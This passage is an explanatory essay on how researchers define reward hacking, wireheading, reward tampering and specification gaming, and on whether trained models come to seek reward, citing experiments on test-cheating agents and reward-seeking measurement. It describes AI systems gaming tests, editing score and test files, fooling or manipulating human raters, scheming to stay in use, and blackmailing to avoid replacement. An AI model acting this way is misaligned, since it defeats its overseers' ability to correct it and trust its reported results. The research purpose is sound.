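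The most direct remedy is to build agents that don't look far ahead. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, start from the worry that reinforcement learning rewards the pursuit of arbitrary power. In the essay, Cohen proposes a "boxed myopic" agent, which tries to maximize reward only within the current episode and spends that episode sealed in the box with a human operator. Any attempt to breach the box ends the episode, so power gained outside would come too late to add to the reward. Cohen thinks the containment is feasible but "a bit of an ordeal" to set up, and he expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

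## How do wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking differ?

Nobody has seen an agent build a fortress around its camera, but researchers have seen many agents earn reward through simpler tricks. Since 2016 they have given these tricks at least half a dozen names. Some of the names mark differences that matter to engineers fixing the system. In other cases, two groups use different names for the same trick or, more confusingly, the same name for different tricks.

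### The boat race

A well-known example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play it. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

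The game counted every hit correctly and awarded the usual points, and the agent did nothing to the score counter. This is like the office robot pushing dirt behind a cabinet, because in both cases the machinery worked but the reward function rewarded the wrong thing. Anyone naming these failures has to decide what the boat has in common with a robot that rewrites its own scoring program.

### The names from 2016 to 2019

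Six months before the boat example appeared, a paper by Amodei and colleagues had described reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem". Reward hacking occurs when the designers' formal objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. The paper lists six ways this can happen. The agent may see only part of what it is supposed to change, a complicated system may contain bugs, and a learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs. A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A program that shows popular adverts in larger type can make them more popular still, until early luck decides which adverts are most popular. The sixth way is wireheading, which includes interfering with a person who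 helps to decide the reward.

"Reward hacking" had not always been the wider term. Reviewing earlier work in 2017, Everitt and colleagues gave it as just another name for wireheading, citing a 2005 book by Hutter. For their own umbrella term they chose "reward corruption". The problem, as they defined it, is to learn to optimise the true reward "in spite of potentially corrupt reward data". They wrote the relation as

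observed reward = Cₛ(true reward),

where Cₛ is whatever happens to the reward in state s. On most of the boat's course Cₛ changes nothing, but in the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high number. For the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, it turns any true reward into a 1. The same formula covers an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and one that watches a person in order to learn what they value and misreads what they do. It fits all these cases because it records only that the two rewards differ. It doesn't record why, so it cannot separate a badly chosen target from a hijacked cable.

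Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on that paper, preferred the name "specification gaming", which refers to the designers' instructions. In April 2018, Krakovna posted *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a collection of solutions that satisfy the stated objective but do not do what the designer intended. Krakovna calls the category "somewhat vague" and limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

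The collection had grown to about 60 examples by 2020, when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues published *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone only testing a learning algorithm would count this as a success. They put the flip on the same spectrum as move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and they know of no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

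Researchers made three attempts to be more exact in 2019. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, defined wireheading as "corrupting the internal structure of the agent" to get the maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. They identified six parts that an agent might corrupt, and the office robot could target any of them.

| Part | What the office robot would do | When it has a reason to |
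|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the number | Always |
| Reward function | Rewrite the scoring program | Always |
| Observation | Replace the camera's picture with a clean one | If the reward depends on the picture |
| Observation function | Reprogram the camera so that every room looks clean | If the reward depends on the picture |
| Belief | Edit its stored estimate of how dirty the office is | If the reward depends on its beliefs |
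| Belief update | Make itself treat all evidence as a sign of cleanliness | If the reward depends on its beliefs |

The right-hand column follows from the rule that an agent gains by changing something only if the change affects its reward. The *AIXIjs* demonstration, with its square that replaces every reward, already covered the first row, and Majha and colleagues tested the next three with variants of that square. In each version, the agent took the shortcut if it could plan far enough ahead. The last two rows show a problem with trying to stop the robot from covering its camera by rewarding it for what it believes about the office, which is that the robot could then edit its beliefs. Majha and colleagues are unsure whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to edit them.

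They also conjectured that wireheading and specification gaming, in which an agent exploits flaws in the reward function's design, are the only two kinds of misalignment. A well-known experiment seems to be a counterexample. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The fault was in the choice of levels, not in the reward function or any tampering by the agent. Krakovna and colleagues could call this a specification problem, because they count the training environment as part of the specification, but Majha and colleagues' narrower definition doesn't cover this case.

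Everitt and colleagues made the second attempt. They treated "reward hacking" and "reward corruption" as names for the same broad failure, and divided it into two types. Following earlier work by Jan Leike and others, they called it "reward gaming" when the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and "reward tampering" when it modifies the process itself. An agent normally changes the world to meet its objective, whereas one that tampers "changes the objective to match reality".

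They divided tampering by its target. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for instance by hacking the program. It can tamper with the program's input, as when a robot glues a picture in front of its camera. If people's ratings train the reward function, the agent can also tamper with this feedback, by stopping someone from giving it or manipulating what they say. By 2021 a revised version of the paper had narrowed "wireheading" to tampering with the program's code or output.

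In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong kept the older word for agents that take over a narrow measurement of their goal. He thinks the CoastRunners boat's behavior is probably not wireheading, because the game is a small world in which driving around and hitting targets is most of what a player is supposed to do. An agent that found a way to score by going in circles in SimCity, where the score stands for building and running a whole city, would look much more like wireheading. Teaching to the test usually does not qualify, since teachers drill pupils in facts and skills anyway.

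One commenter replied that they had replaced the word "wireheading" with "gaming" and "tampering", a scheme that matches that of Everitt and colleagues. The commenter preferred these terms because a phrase such as "reward function tampering" is fairly clear even without a definition. Armstrong's wireheading became "tampering with goal measurement" in this scheme.

### A formal definition and three later ones

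*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

This is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the office manager values clean floors and clean windows at 1 each, but the reward function checks only the floors.

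| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Floors and windows | 1 | 2 |
| Floors only | 1 | 1 |
| Windows only | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is unsafe if a policy can involve chance, even though an increase in the proxy between any two rows never comes with a fall in the true reward. A robot that cleans everything nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. If training makes it clean only the floors every day, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

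Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward function can usually be hacked. If the agent can adopt any mixture of behaviours, and the proxy and the true reward function don't rank all policies in the same order, the proxy is unhackable only if one of the two functions gives the same reward whatever happens. Their definition compares the two functions and doesn't depend on whether the agent has tampered with anything. The paper also appears under the title *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, but the text of that version still uses "reward hacking" for the failure. "Gaming" is therefore another word for hacking here, whereas Everitt and colleagues use it in a sense that excludes tampering.

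"Specification gaming" causes similar confusion. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 article lists avoiding reward tampering as one of three challenges in solving specification gaming, and Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) calls tampering "a specific, more troubling form of specification gaming". Anthropic compares it to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to a salary. Both treat tampering as part of specification gaming, while Majha and colleagues treat specification gaming and wireheading as separate. Everitt and Leike, who co-wrote the 2020 article, used "specification gaming" for the whole category and "reward gaming" for only the half that excludes tampering.

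In November 2025, Africa and Ting again placed wireheading inside reward hacking, as the part "specific to tampering with the observation channel". But they also describe reward hacking as exploiting a reward function that correctly measures what it was built to measure, but not what its designers wanted. That description, taken strictly, would exclude wireheading, which corrupts the measurement itself. Wireheading is a kind of reward hacking only if reward hacking has the broader meaning that Amodei and colleagues gave it.

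*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which concerns why a model acts as it does. It defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. It calls reward hacking "a specific behavioral strategy to maximize reward". A model can do either without the other. For example, it might always add a line that skips difficult tests, out of a narrow habit learned in training, without representing its grader at all. A reward-seeking model might also keep its promises, but only because it believes the grader is checking for honesty.

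They separate both of these from "metagaming", which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) had discussed that March in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the story the model has been given. A model can metagame and then ignore the grader's criteria, or even act against them. It can also seek reward without metagaming, if everything it believes about its grader comes from the story itself.

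### Six cases under five definitions

Reward hacking in the broad sense covers all six cases below, as do reward corruption and the 2020 version of specification gaming. The narrower definitions differ in which cases they cover. Some of the verdicts are the authors' own, such as Armstrong's on the boat, and the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | Armstrong | Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | Africa and Ting |
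|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boat circles for points | Other reward hacking | Specification gaming | Probably not wireheading | Gaming | Other reward hacking |
| A robot covers its camera | Unclear | Wireheading | Wireheading | Input tampering | Wireheading |
| An agent edits the file that holds its score | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading | Function tampering | Wireheading |
| An agent manipulates its human rater | Wireheading | Unclear | Wireheading | Feedback tampering | Wireheading |
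| A model inflates the grade it gives itself | Unclear | Specification gaming | Wireheading | Gaming | Wireheading |
| A model writes code only to pass the tests | Other reward hacking | Specification gaming | Unclear | Gaming | Other reward hacking |

The table has no column for Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking because none of the six descriptions is enough to tell whether it applies. The behavior in each could come from a habit or from a belief about the grader.

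The edited score file is the only case labelled tampering or wireheading in every column. Editing the file is closest to function tampering if it stores the reward program's output, and is input tampering if the program reads it to calculate the reward.

Manipulating a human rater is hard to place in Majha and colleagues' classification, because a person is not part of the agent's internal structure and manipulating one is more than exploiting a flaw in a formula. Armstrong says an AI that threatens the people who decide its reward is "clearly wireheading". Subtler manipulation is harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball from people's judgements. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that the person watching thought it had succeeded. The hand fooled the rater with a misleading view, without pressuring anyone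 or changing any code, so the case resembles the covered camera as much as the threatened human. Africa and Ting mention the hand as an example of reward hacking but do not say whether it is also wireheading.

The largest disagreement is over a model that inflates its own grade. In Africa and Ting's set-up, a model writes an answer and then grades it, and the grade is its reward. They count a dishonestly high grade as wireheading because the model directly controls the measurement. But the model doesn't have to break into anything, because the designers have connected its output to its reward. By Everitt and colleagues' test, this is gaming, because the model exploits a badly designed process without modifying it.

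Armstrong allows that "extreme cases" of teaching to the test might count as wireheading, so it is unclear whether code that only passes the tests would count. A program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer seems extreme enough. One commenter read Armstrong's definition as covering specification gaming that is "egregious in its focus on the measurement channel", which would probably include such a program.

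### A better reward or a better protected one

Another commenter on Armstrong's essay asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking. The commenter argued that the remedy is always a reward function that matches the real goals, or several functions with diminishing returns, so that abusing any one of them soon stops being worthwhile. Someone replied that different failures might need different remedies.

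The boat and the edited file show that the answer is right. Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat's circling as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some measure of progress. Suppose the boat earned 1 point for each buoy it moved forward along the course and lost 1 for each buoy it moved back. A lap that took it from buoy 10 to buoy 13 and back again would earn

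3 − 3 = 0.

A hundred laps would also earn nothing, while finishing a course of 40 buoys would earn 40 (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so the new reward function removes the reason to circle.

A better reward function would not stop an agent that could edit its score file, because such an agent replaces the number after the function has computed it. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent that can reach its own parts may misuse them even when its reward function is perfect. In such cases engineers have to protect the reward or remove the agent's motive for changing it, though locking the file would not change the boat's behavior.

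Capping the reward can prevent some of these failures but not others. In the earlier console example, if the reward could not exceed the 1 per step that honest work earns, taking over the console would be worth about 12 and honest work 20, so the agent would keep working. This depends on honest work already earning the maximum. Amodei and colleagues warn that a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes, since the reward it gets for seeing no dirt is no higher than normal.

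The three types of tampering also need different protection. To stop gaming, Everitt and colleagues see promise in letting people correct the reward function as the agent works. If people see the boat circling, they can give it a lower score. But the agent may then gain by keeping them from responding or by persuading them to approve of what it does. Locking the reward program protects neither the people whose feedback trains it nor the camera. Protecting the camera requires other sources of information or one of the changes to the agent's goal that Hibbard and Everitt proposed.

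Other distinctions are only verbal. An engineer would repair the boat's reward function the same way whether the failure was called reward gaming, specification gaming or reward hacking. Even the dispute over the inflated self-grade has little practical effect. Africa and Ting recommend that a model's self-grade should not determine its reward. Someone who called the behaviour gaming would also replace the self-grade with a better reward function, such as one based on an outside judge.

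The difference between reward hacking and reward-seeking affects how developers can fix the problem. If a model skips difficult tests out of habit, its developers can block the line of code that skips them and train the habit away. A model that works out what its grader rewards may look for another loophole. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour might change what such a model believes its grader rewards without changing its underlying preferences.

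### Reward hacking without a reward

By 2026 many writers were using "reward hacking" for almost any kind of cheating on a measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as pursuing an undesirable strategy that "scores highly but is not the intended behavior". Rogero argues that this doesn't require reinforcement learning, only that one measure stand in for another. One example is an image classifier trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. It did so partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. Højmark and colleagues cite the same classifier as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons, but they don't call it reward hacking.

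*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* also includes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it also happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained further models on some of their answers. The case fits the definition of reward hacking given by Amodei and colleagues, who had listed feedback loops among its causes, but it involves no tampering and needs no intention to cheat.

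Some authors use "reward hacking" even more broadly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to AI models, has a section on reward hacking that mentions reward tampering and cheating on tests. It also covers a model that blackmails people when it faces replacement, and models whose deceptive behaviour survives safety training. But a model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement is not necessarily getting a high score for it. If "reward hacking" includes such cases, it means little more than misbehaviour.

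*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes cheating that is easy to recognise but involves no training reward. Vaid defines reward hacking as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The examples include rewriting test files, which Everitt and colleagues would call tampering, and writing code that merely outputs the expected answer, which they would call gaming. In the experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code just to pass. All the agents were released models with fixed weights, so nothing they did in the experiment could strengthen or weaken their habits.

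They may still have brought the habit from earlier training, in which passing tests did earn reward, and that would partly justify the name. But the agents were also sensitive to what seemed permissible. Of 68 agents working alone who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with no teammates' work to look at cheated. The word "accepted" was the nearest thing to a reward in the experiment, but Vaid thinks it may have worked as permission.

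The experiment had no reward function or reward signal, so changing the one or locking the other could not have helped these agents. Repairing the faulty test would have removed the reason to cheat. Vaid found that warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating even when the test was left faulty. When one team member cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning, 2 did.

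## Is reward what a trained agent wants?

If Vaid's agents brought their habit of cheating from earlier training, the habit outlasted the reward that produced it. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward usually works this way. It changes the policy during training, but that process doesn't guarantee that the finished policy values reward or even represents it.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward with the task left undone to finishing the task and getting no reward. A robot could get a lot of reward by cleaning and still not be a reward optimizer, because it would choose a clean floor over the reward. Turner expected that trained agents might develop some interest in reward, but less than in the things they had been rewarded for doing.

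Because "reward" suggests pleasure, Turner proposes calling it a "cognition-updater." Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press strengthens the robot's trash-collecting routines. Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history gives it a reason to want that. If it cares about collecting trash, it has a reason to avoid pressing the button, because it can foresee becoming a robot that presses the button and leaves trash on the floor. Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, added that the robot might still want to control the button to stop people from using it to change what the robot cares about. That would be dangerous, but the robot would be protecting its goals rather than pursuing reward.

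Turner rejects the objection that, because training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, the surviving policies should be ones that aim at reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that think about their genetic fitness, because it kept those that left the most descendants, but it did not. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects exactly as strongly as it favours getting reward.

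### An action nobody tries

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly after seeing how its actions turned out. The simplest of them changes the policy's settings, θ, after each attempt by the rule

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a).

Here a is the action that the agent took, π(a) is the probability that the policy gave it, and G is the total reward that followed. The term ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely, and the step size α sets how far to move them. Reward appears in the rule only as a multiplier on the size of the change. The policy doesn't receive G as an instruction, and it need not contain anything that represents G.

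Take a policy that keeps one number for each action, with a higher number making the action more likely. On average, an attempt changes an action's number by

α × π(a) × (G(a) − average G),

where G(a) is what the action earns. The term π(a) means that the reward for a very rare action has almost no effect on average. If the agent never takes the action, its reward has no effect at all, however large it would have been.

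Return to the office robot, which earns 40 for an hour of cleaning and 30,000 for rewriting its scoring program. Suppose these are its only two choices, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on the second in any attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. More than nine robots in ten would finish this training without ever tampering. The hours they spent cleaning would hardly change their policies, which were already almost certain to clean.

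The unlucky robot is another matter. With a step size of 0.0002, one success at rewriting the program raises the chance of its doing so again from 0.01 per cent to about 94 per cent. (Many practical algorithms, including the widely used PPO, limit how much one update can change the policy, so the robot would probably need several successes.)

Longer training makes a discovery more likely. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the trick, 10,000 attempts would find it about 63 per cent of the time, and 100,000 would almost certainly find it. But the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and reaching the memory that holds the reward in a well-built training system should be much harder. If the chance were one in a trillion, even a billion attempts would find it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The equation therefore supports Turner about tricks that an agent never tries, and his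 critics about tricks within its reach. It also leads to Turner's practical advice to keep the button away from the agent until the agent can understand how pressing it would affect the agent itself, as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

### Wireheading without wanting reward

Even the robot that has learned to rewrite its program may not want reward, because training has strengthened a sequence of keystrokes. Leo Gao made this point in a 2022 reply to Turner. He agreed that reinforcement learning doesn't by default produce policies that aim at reward, but denied that this rules out wireheading.

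Gao separates the policy from the learning algorithm that adjusts it. The algorithm searches for policies that score well, and if the agent can affect the computer it runs on, some of the best-scoring policies tamper with the reward. One such policy might aim for a large number in a certain part of the computer's memory, and another might aim to make a transistor misfire. Whether training finds any of these policies depends on how thoroughly the algorithm searches, how easy the tampering is, and which kinds of policy the network learns most easily.

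On this account, a policy cannot aim for "reward" as such, only for some particular fact about the world, such as a large number in memory slot 12. If engineers moved the reward to slot 13, a robot that aims for a large number in slot 12 would keep filling that slot, although doing so would no longer affect the learning algorithm. Gao thought that training would not select a policy that aimed for a number in a disconnected slot. One reader objected that it could, because a policy that fills the slot and later disconnects the learning algorithm earns as much reward, up to that moment, as one that leaves the connection in place.

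Nearly all definitions of wireheading describe what an agent does to its reward, not what it wants, so a habit of tampering with reward is enough to meet them. But whether the agent wants reward affects what it does next. A habit of typing certain code gives the robot no reason to build a fortress around its computer, as Cohen's planning agent would.

Gao applies the same reasoning to people. The brain's reward circuitry acts as the learning algorithm, and the person identifies with the rest of the brain, which is the policy. Someone who has never had an electrode implanted may understand that the current would be rewarding and still refuse it, because that understanding is part of the policy, and the reward has not yet changed the policy. Addiction happens when the policy fails to foresee what the first dose will do.

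Turner also uses people as evidence, with much the same argument that Hibbard made about methamphetamine. But one of Turner's examples supports the opposite conclusion. Turner expects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner adds, correctly, that pleasure may not be the brain's learning signal. The experiments on wanting and liking give good grounds for distinguishing the two, so whether people like pleasure can't settle whether a trained agent wants reward.

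### Agents that plan

Critics have focused on the fact that the robot in the policy-gradient example does not look ahead, while many agents do. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer known as gwern disputed Turner's conclusion for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would aim at reward, but doubts that any real training process comes close to it. Turner also suspects that whether an agent aims at reward depends on how much of its behaviour comes from searching through possible plans when it acts.

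It also depends on what the agent uses to score the plans. Two office robots might both understand exactly what the scoring program does but never have touched it. If one is a reward maximiser, it compares 30,000 with 40 and starts typing, without first having to discover the trick by accident. If the other scores each plan by values it has learned from experience, which put a lot of weight on clean floors and none on computer terminals, it carries on cleaning.

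The second design resembles the brain-like agents that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described. One part of such an agent generates plans, another rates how appealing they are, and reward then adjusts how the second part rates plans. The agent adopts a plan to seize the reward signal only if the second part already rates that idea as appealing. That rating depends on what the agent was thinking about when it received earlier rewards. If a robot often thinks "this will earn reward" before it cleans, some of the credit for the reward may go to that thought.

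A comment on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* claims that planning with learned values solves wireheading altogether, because a robot that judges plans by its present values would reject plans to break its camera or change its reward function. This is close to Everitt's current-reward-function optimisation, except that the values come from training rather than from a programmer.

Another commenter replied that somebody still has to make sure training supplies the right values. Learned values may already favour tampering, and tampering with the reward could help an agent preserve the values it has. The commenter imagined starting the judge of the agent's plans from a language model, and guessed that it would give a high rating to a plan described as typing a command that will make you feel amazingly good. This could happen even if the agent had never tried the command, because the judge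 would already have learned about pleasure from text.

A single bad experience can also corrupt learned values. Suppose the second robot values rewriting the program at 0, and someone makes it do so once. With a step of 0.1, the simple learning rule from the office example raises that value to 3,000, far above the 40 for cleaning. The robot now has its own reason to rewrite the program again. Niven's dealer relied on the same effect when he gave away a free sample.

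### Models that have read about reward

Turner originally gave another reason to doubt that agents would come to value reward. Early in training, an agent knows nothing about its reward signal, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. By the time it learns about reward, it will already care about other things. Turner said that expecting it to value reward is like expecting a robot that puts away trash in a blue room to develop a passion for blue walls.

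This argument fails for language models, and Turner withdrew it in 2025. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning and stories about machines that crave reward. A thought such as "the grader will check for this" can therefore occur from the start, and if it leads to a better answer, training will strengthen it. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, so some critics go too far when they say that Turner's essay covered a narrow, obsolete class of agents that leaves out language models. The rule for updating the policy is much the same, and the difference is what the policy knows beforehand.

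In a 2022 scenario, Ajeya Cotra had already considered an AI that understands its own training and learns a wide range of tasks from human feedback. The people rating it make mistakes, so it sometimes gets less reward for being honest. Each time this happens, training favours a model that works out what its raters will approve of over one that simply tries to be honest. Better raters would make these cases rarer, but Cotra expected some to remain.

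In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of model that might pursue reward during training. One values reward for its own sake. The other has a different goal and pursues reward because its developers may retrain it if it scores badly. The second kind would have no interest in reward once it was safe from retraining, so its good behaviour during training is a poor guide to what it does afterwards.

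By 2025 Turner considered reward optimizers more likely than before, for three reasons. Models now know what reward is before they are trained on it. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may begin to act it out. Finally, language models had proved easier to give a priority of any sort than Turner expected, so a developer could probably make one put reward first just by telling it to.

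Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by itself, and has said what would prove the prediction wrong. Someone would have to publish a case in which a model chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across many kinds of task. The model would have to try to influence the signal itself, and its developers must not have told it or shown it how to pursue reward. Writing code that only passes the tests doesn't count, and Turner calls that specification gaming because it leaves the reward signal alone.

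Some readers accepted this distinction but doubted that it mattered. They argued that a model willing to do anything to make its work look successful could be dangerous whether or not it would also overwrite the reward number in memory, and that after training there is often no such number to overwrite. Others answered that the distinction affects what developers should prioritize. If models sought the reward signal itself, protecting it would be much more urgent, and developers would have less reason to worry that training had given models some unrelated goal.

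### Which motives does training favour?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) try to put these competing predictions into one framework. They ask what a motive would make a model do during training, and whether that behavior would cause training to strengthen the motive. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motive would do as well as possible.

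| Motive | Why the model gets high reward in training | What it might do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something close to it | Reward is the aim | Keep pleasing whatever is grading it |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | High reward keeps it in use | Try to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrower motives | Each one fits some of the tasks | Depends on the patches |

Developers could not tell the three possibilities apart by watching the model during training, because all three lead to the same behaviour then. They might separate some of them by credibly offering the model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward would accept, but one that wants to remain in use would refuse, because it would expect its developers to train away whatever had led it to accept.

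The framework also shows why some wireheading would not reinforce itself. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where its developers record the rewards. If it raises the number by passing tests, its reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. But if the learning algorithm doesn't read its rewards from that file, editing the file won't cause training to strengthen the motive. Training may therefore favor such motives while the model is too weak to reach the log and disfavor them once it can.

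A patchwork is the closest of the three to what Turner described. Mallen and Shlegeris object that a model keeps meeting tasks for which it has no patch. If the model can work out what would score well on such a task, training will strengthen the general motive that led it to do so. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case a few patches would be enough. A patchwork might also run faster, because it skips the reasoning about what the grader will reward.

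Real training need not produce any of the three, since it stops well short of the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without learning cheats that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. Developers also test models before release and retrain those that behave badly, which may remove models that seek reward too openly.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Shlegeris works, divides the first row more finely. It distinguishes a model that cares about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted rewards that follow it, from one that wants its developers to keep using it, even if that means giving up reward. A model that has only learned to write in the expected answers to faulty tests belongs in neither group, because Redwood Research treats that behaviour as a rote pattern.

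This framework organises hypotheses but provides little evidence about which is true. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the framework leaves out a model's own reflection on what it wants, which may be the main influence. It also warns against inferring motives from reward hacking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct attempt to measure such a motive is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Its premise is that if a model chooses its behaviour by what it believes the grader rewards, changing that belief should change the behaviour.

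Stating a preference in the prompt would not work well. The claims had to be false, and some were silly, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain style of quotation mark. Capable models also recognise a stated preference as a test. In earlier trials, one model chose what users wanted because it thought the real graders would reward that.

So the experimenters gave the model the belief by training it further. For each false claim, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos, all written as if the claim were true. They then trained the model on these documents the same way it had first learned from ordinary text. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might simply have copied such an example.

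Teaching a model only one belief gave misleading results. A model told that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The experimenters saw this with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that EU law favored one style, it inferred that the leadership would endorse EU law and switched to that style.

They therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred a feature, f, while users preferred its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

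gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it.

Suppose f is the use of double quotation marks, and the first copy uses them in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent (the figures are invented). The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the users would have a gap of zero, even if it had always tended to use double quotes. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

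Højmark and colleagues calculated averages using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). A rise from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 50 to 67 per cent each roughly double the odds, so they count about equally. Without this adjustment, a feature that a model almost always or almost never used could have little effect on the average.

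They chose features with no right answer: single or double quotation marks, two ways of building a list in Python, and two ways of handling errors. They used the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as the authorities, and expected the law to matter least.

To check the method, the experimenters trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, it showed the copy trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The experimenters attribute this result to the copy rather than the measurement, because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training had only a weak effect. That is plausible, and the training did move the copy toward users,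 but the method is still better at detecting changes than at ranking authorities.

### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable, and none had gone through safety training. The experimenters trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

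On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. In pairs without the grader, such as users against the leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is the most persuasive part of the result, because if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, or more inclined to obey whoever the documents described, the other gaps should have grown too.

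The trend was clear on short programming tasks and on tasks that involved a promise. It was weaker and more mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma, and the experimenters do not know why.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Redwood rewarded these models for passing programming tests, without checking how, and both learned to edit the test files. The figures below are for short tasks and the choice between ways of building a list, averaged over the three authorities opposed to the grader.

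| Model | Gap before | Gap after training to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
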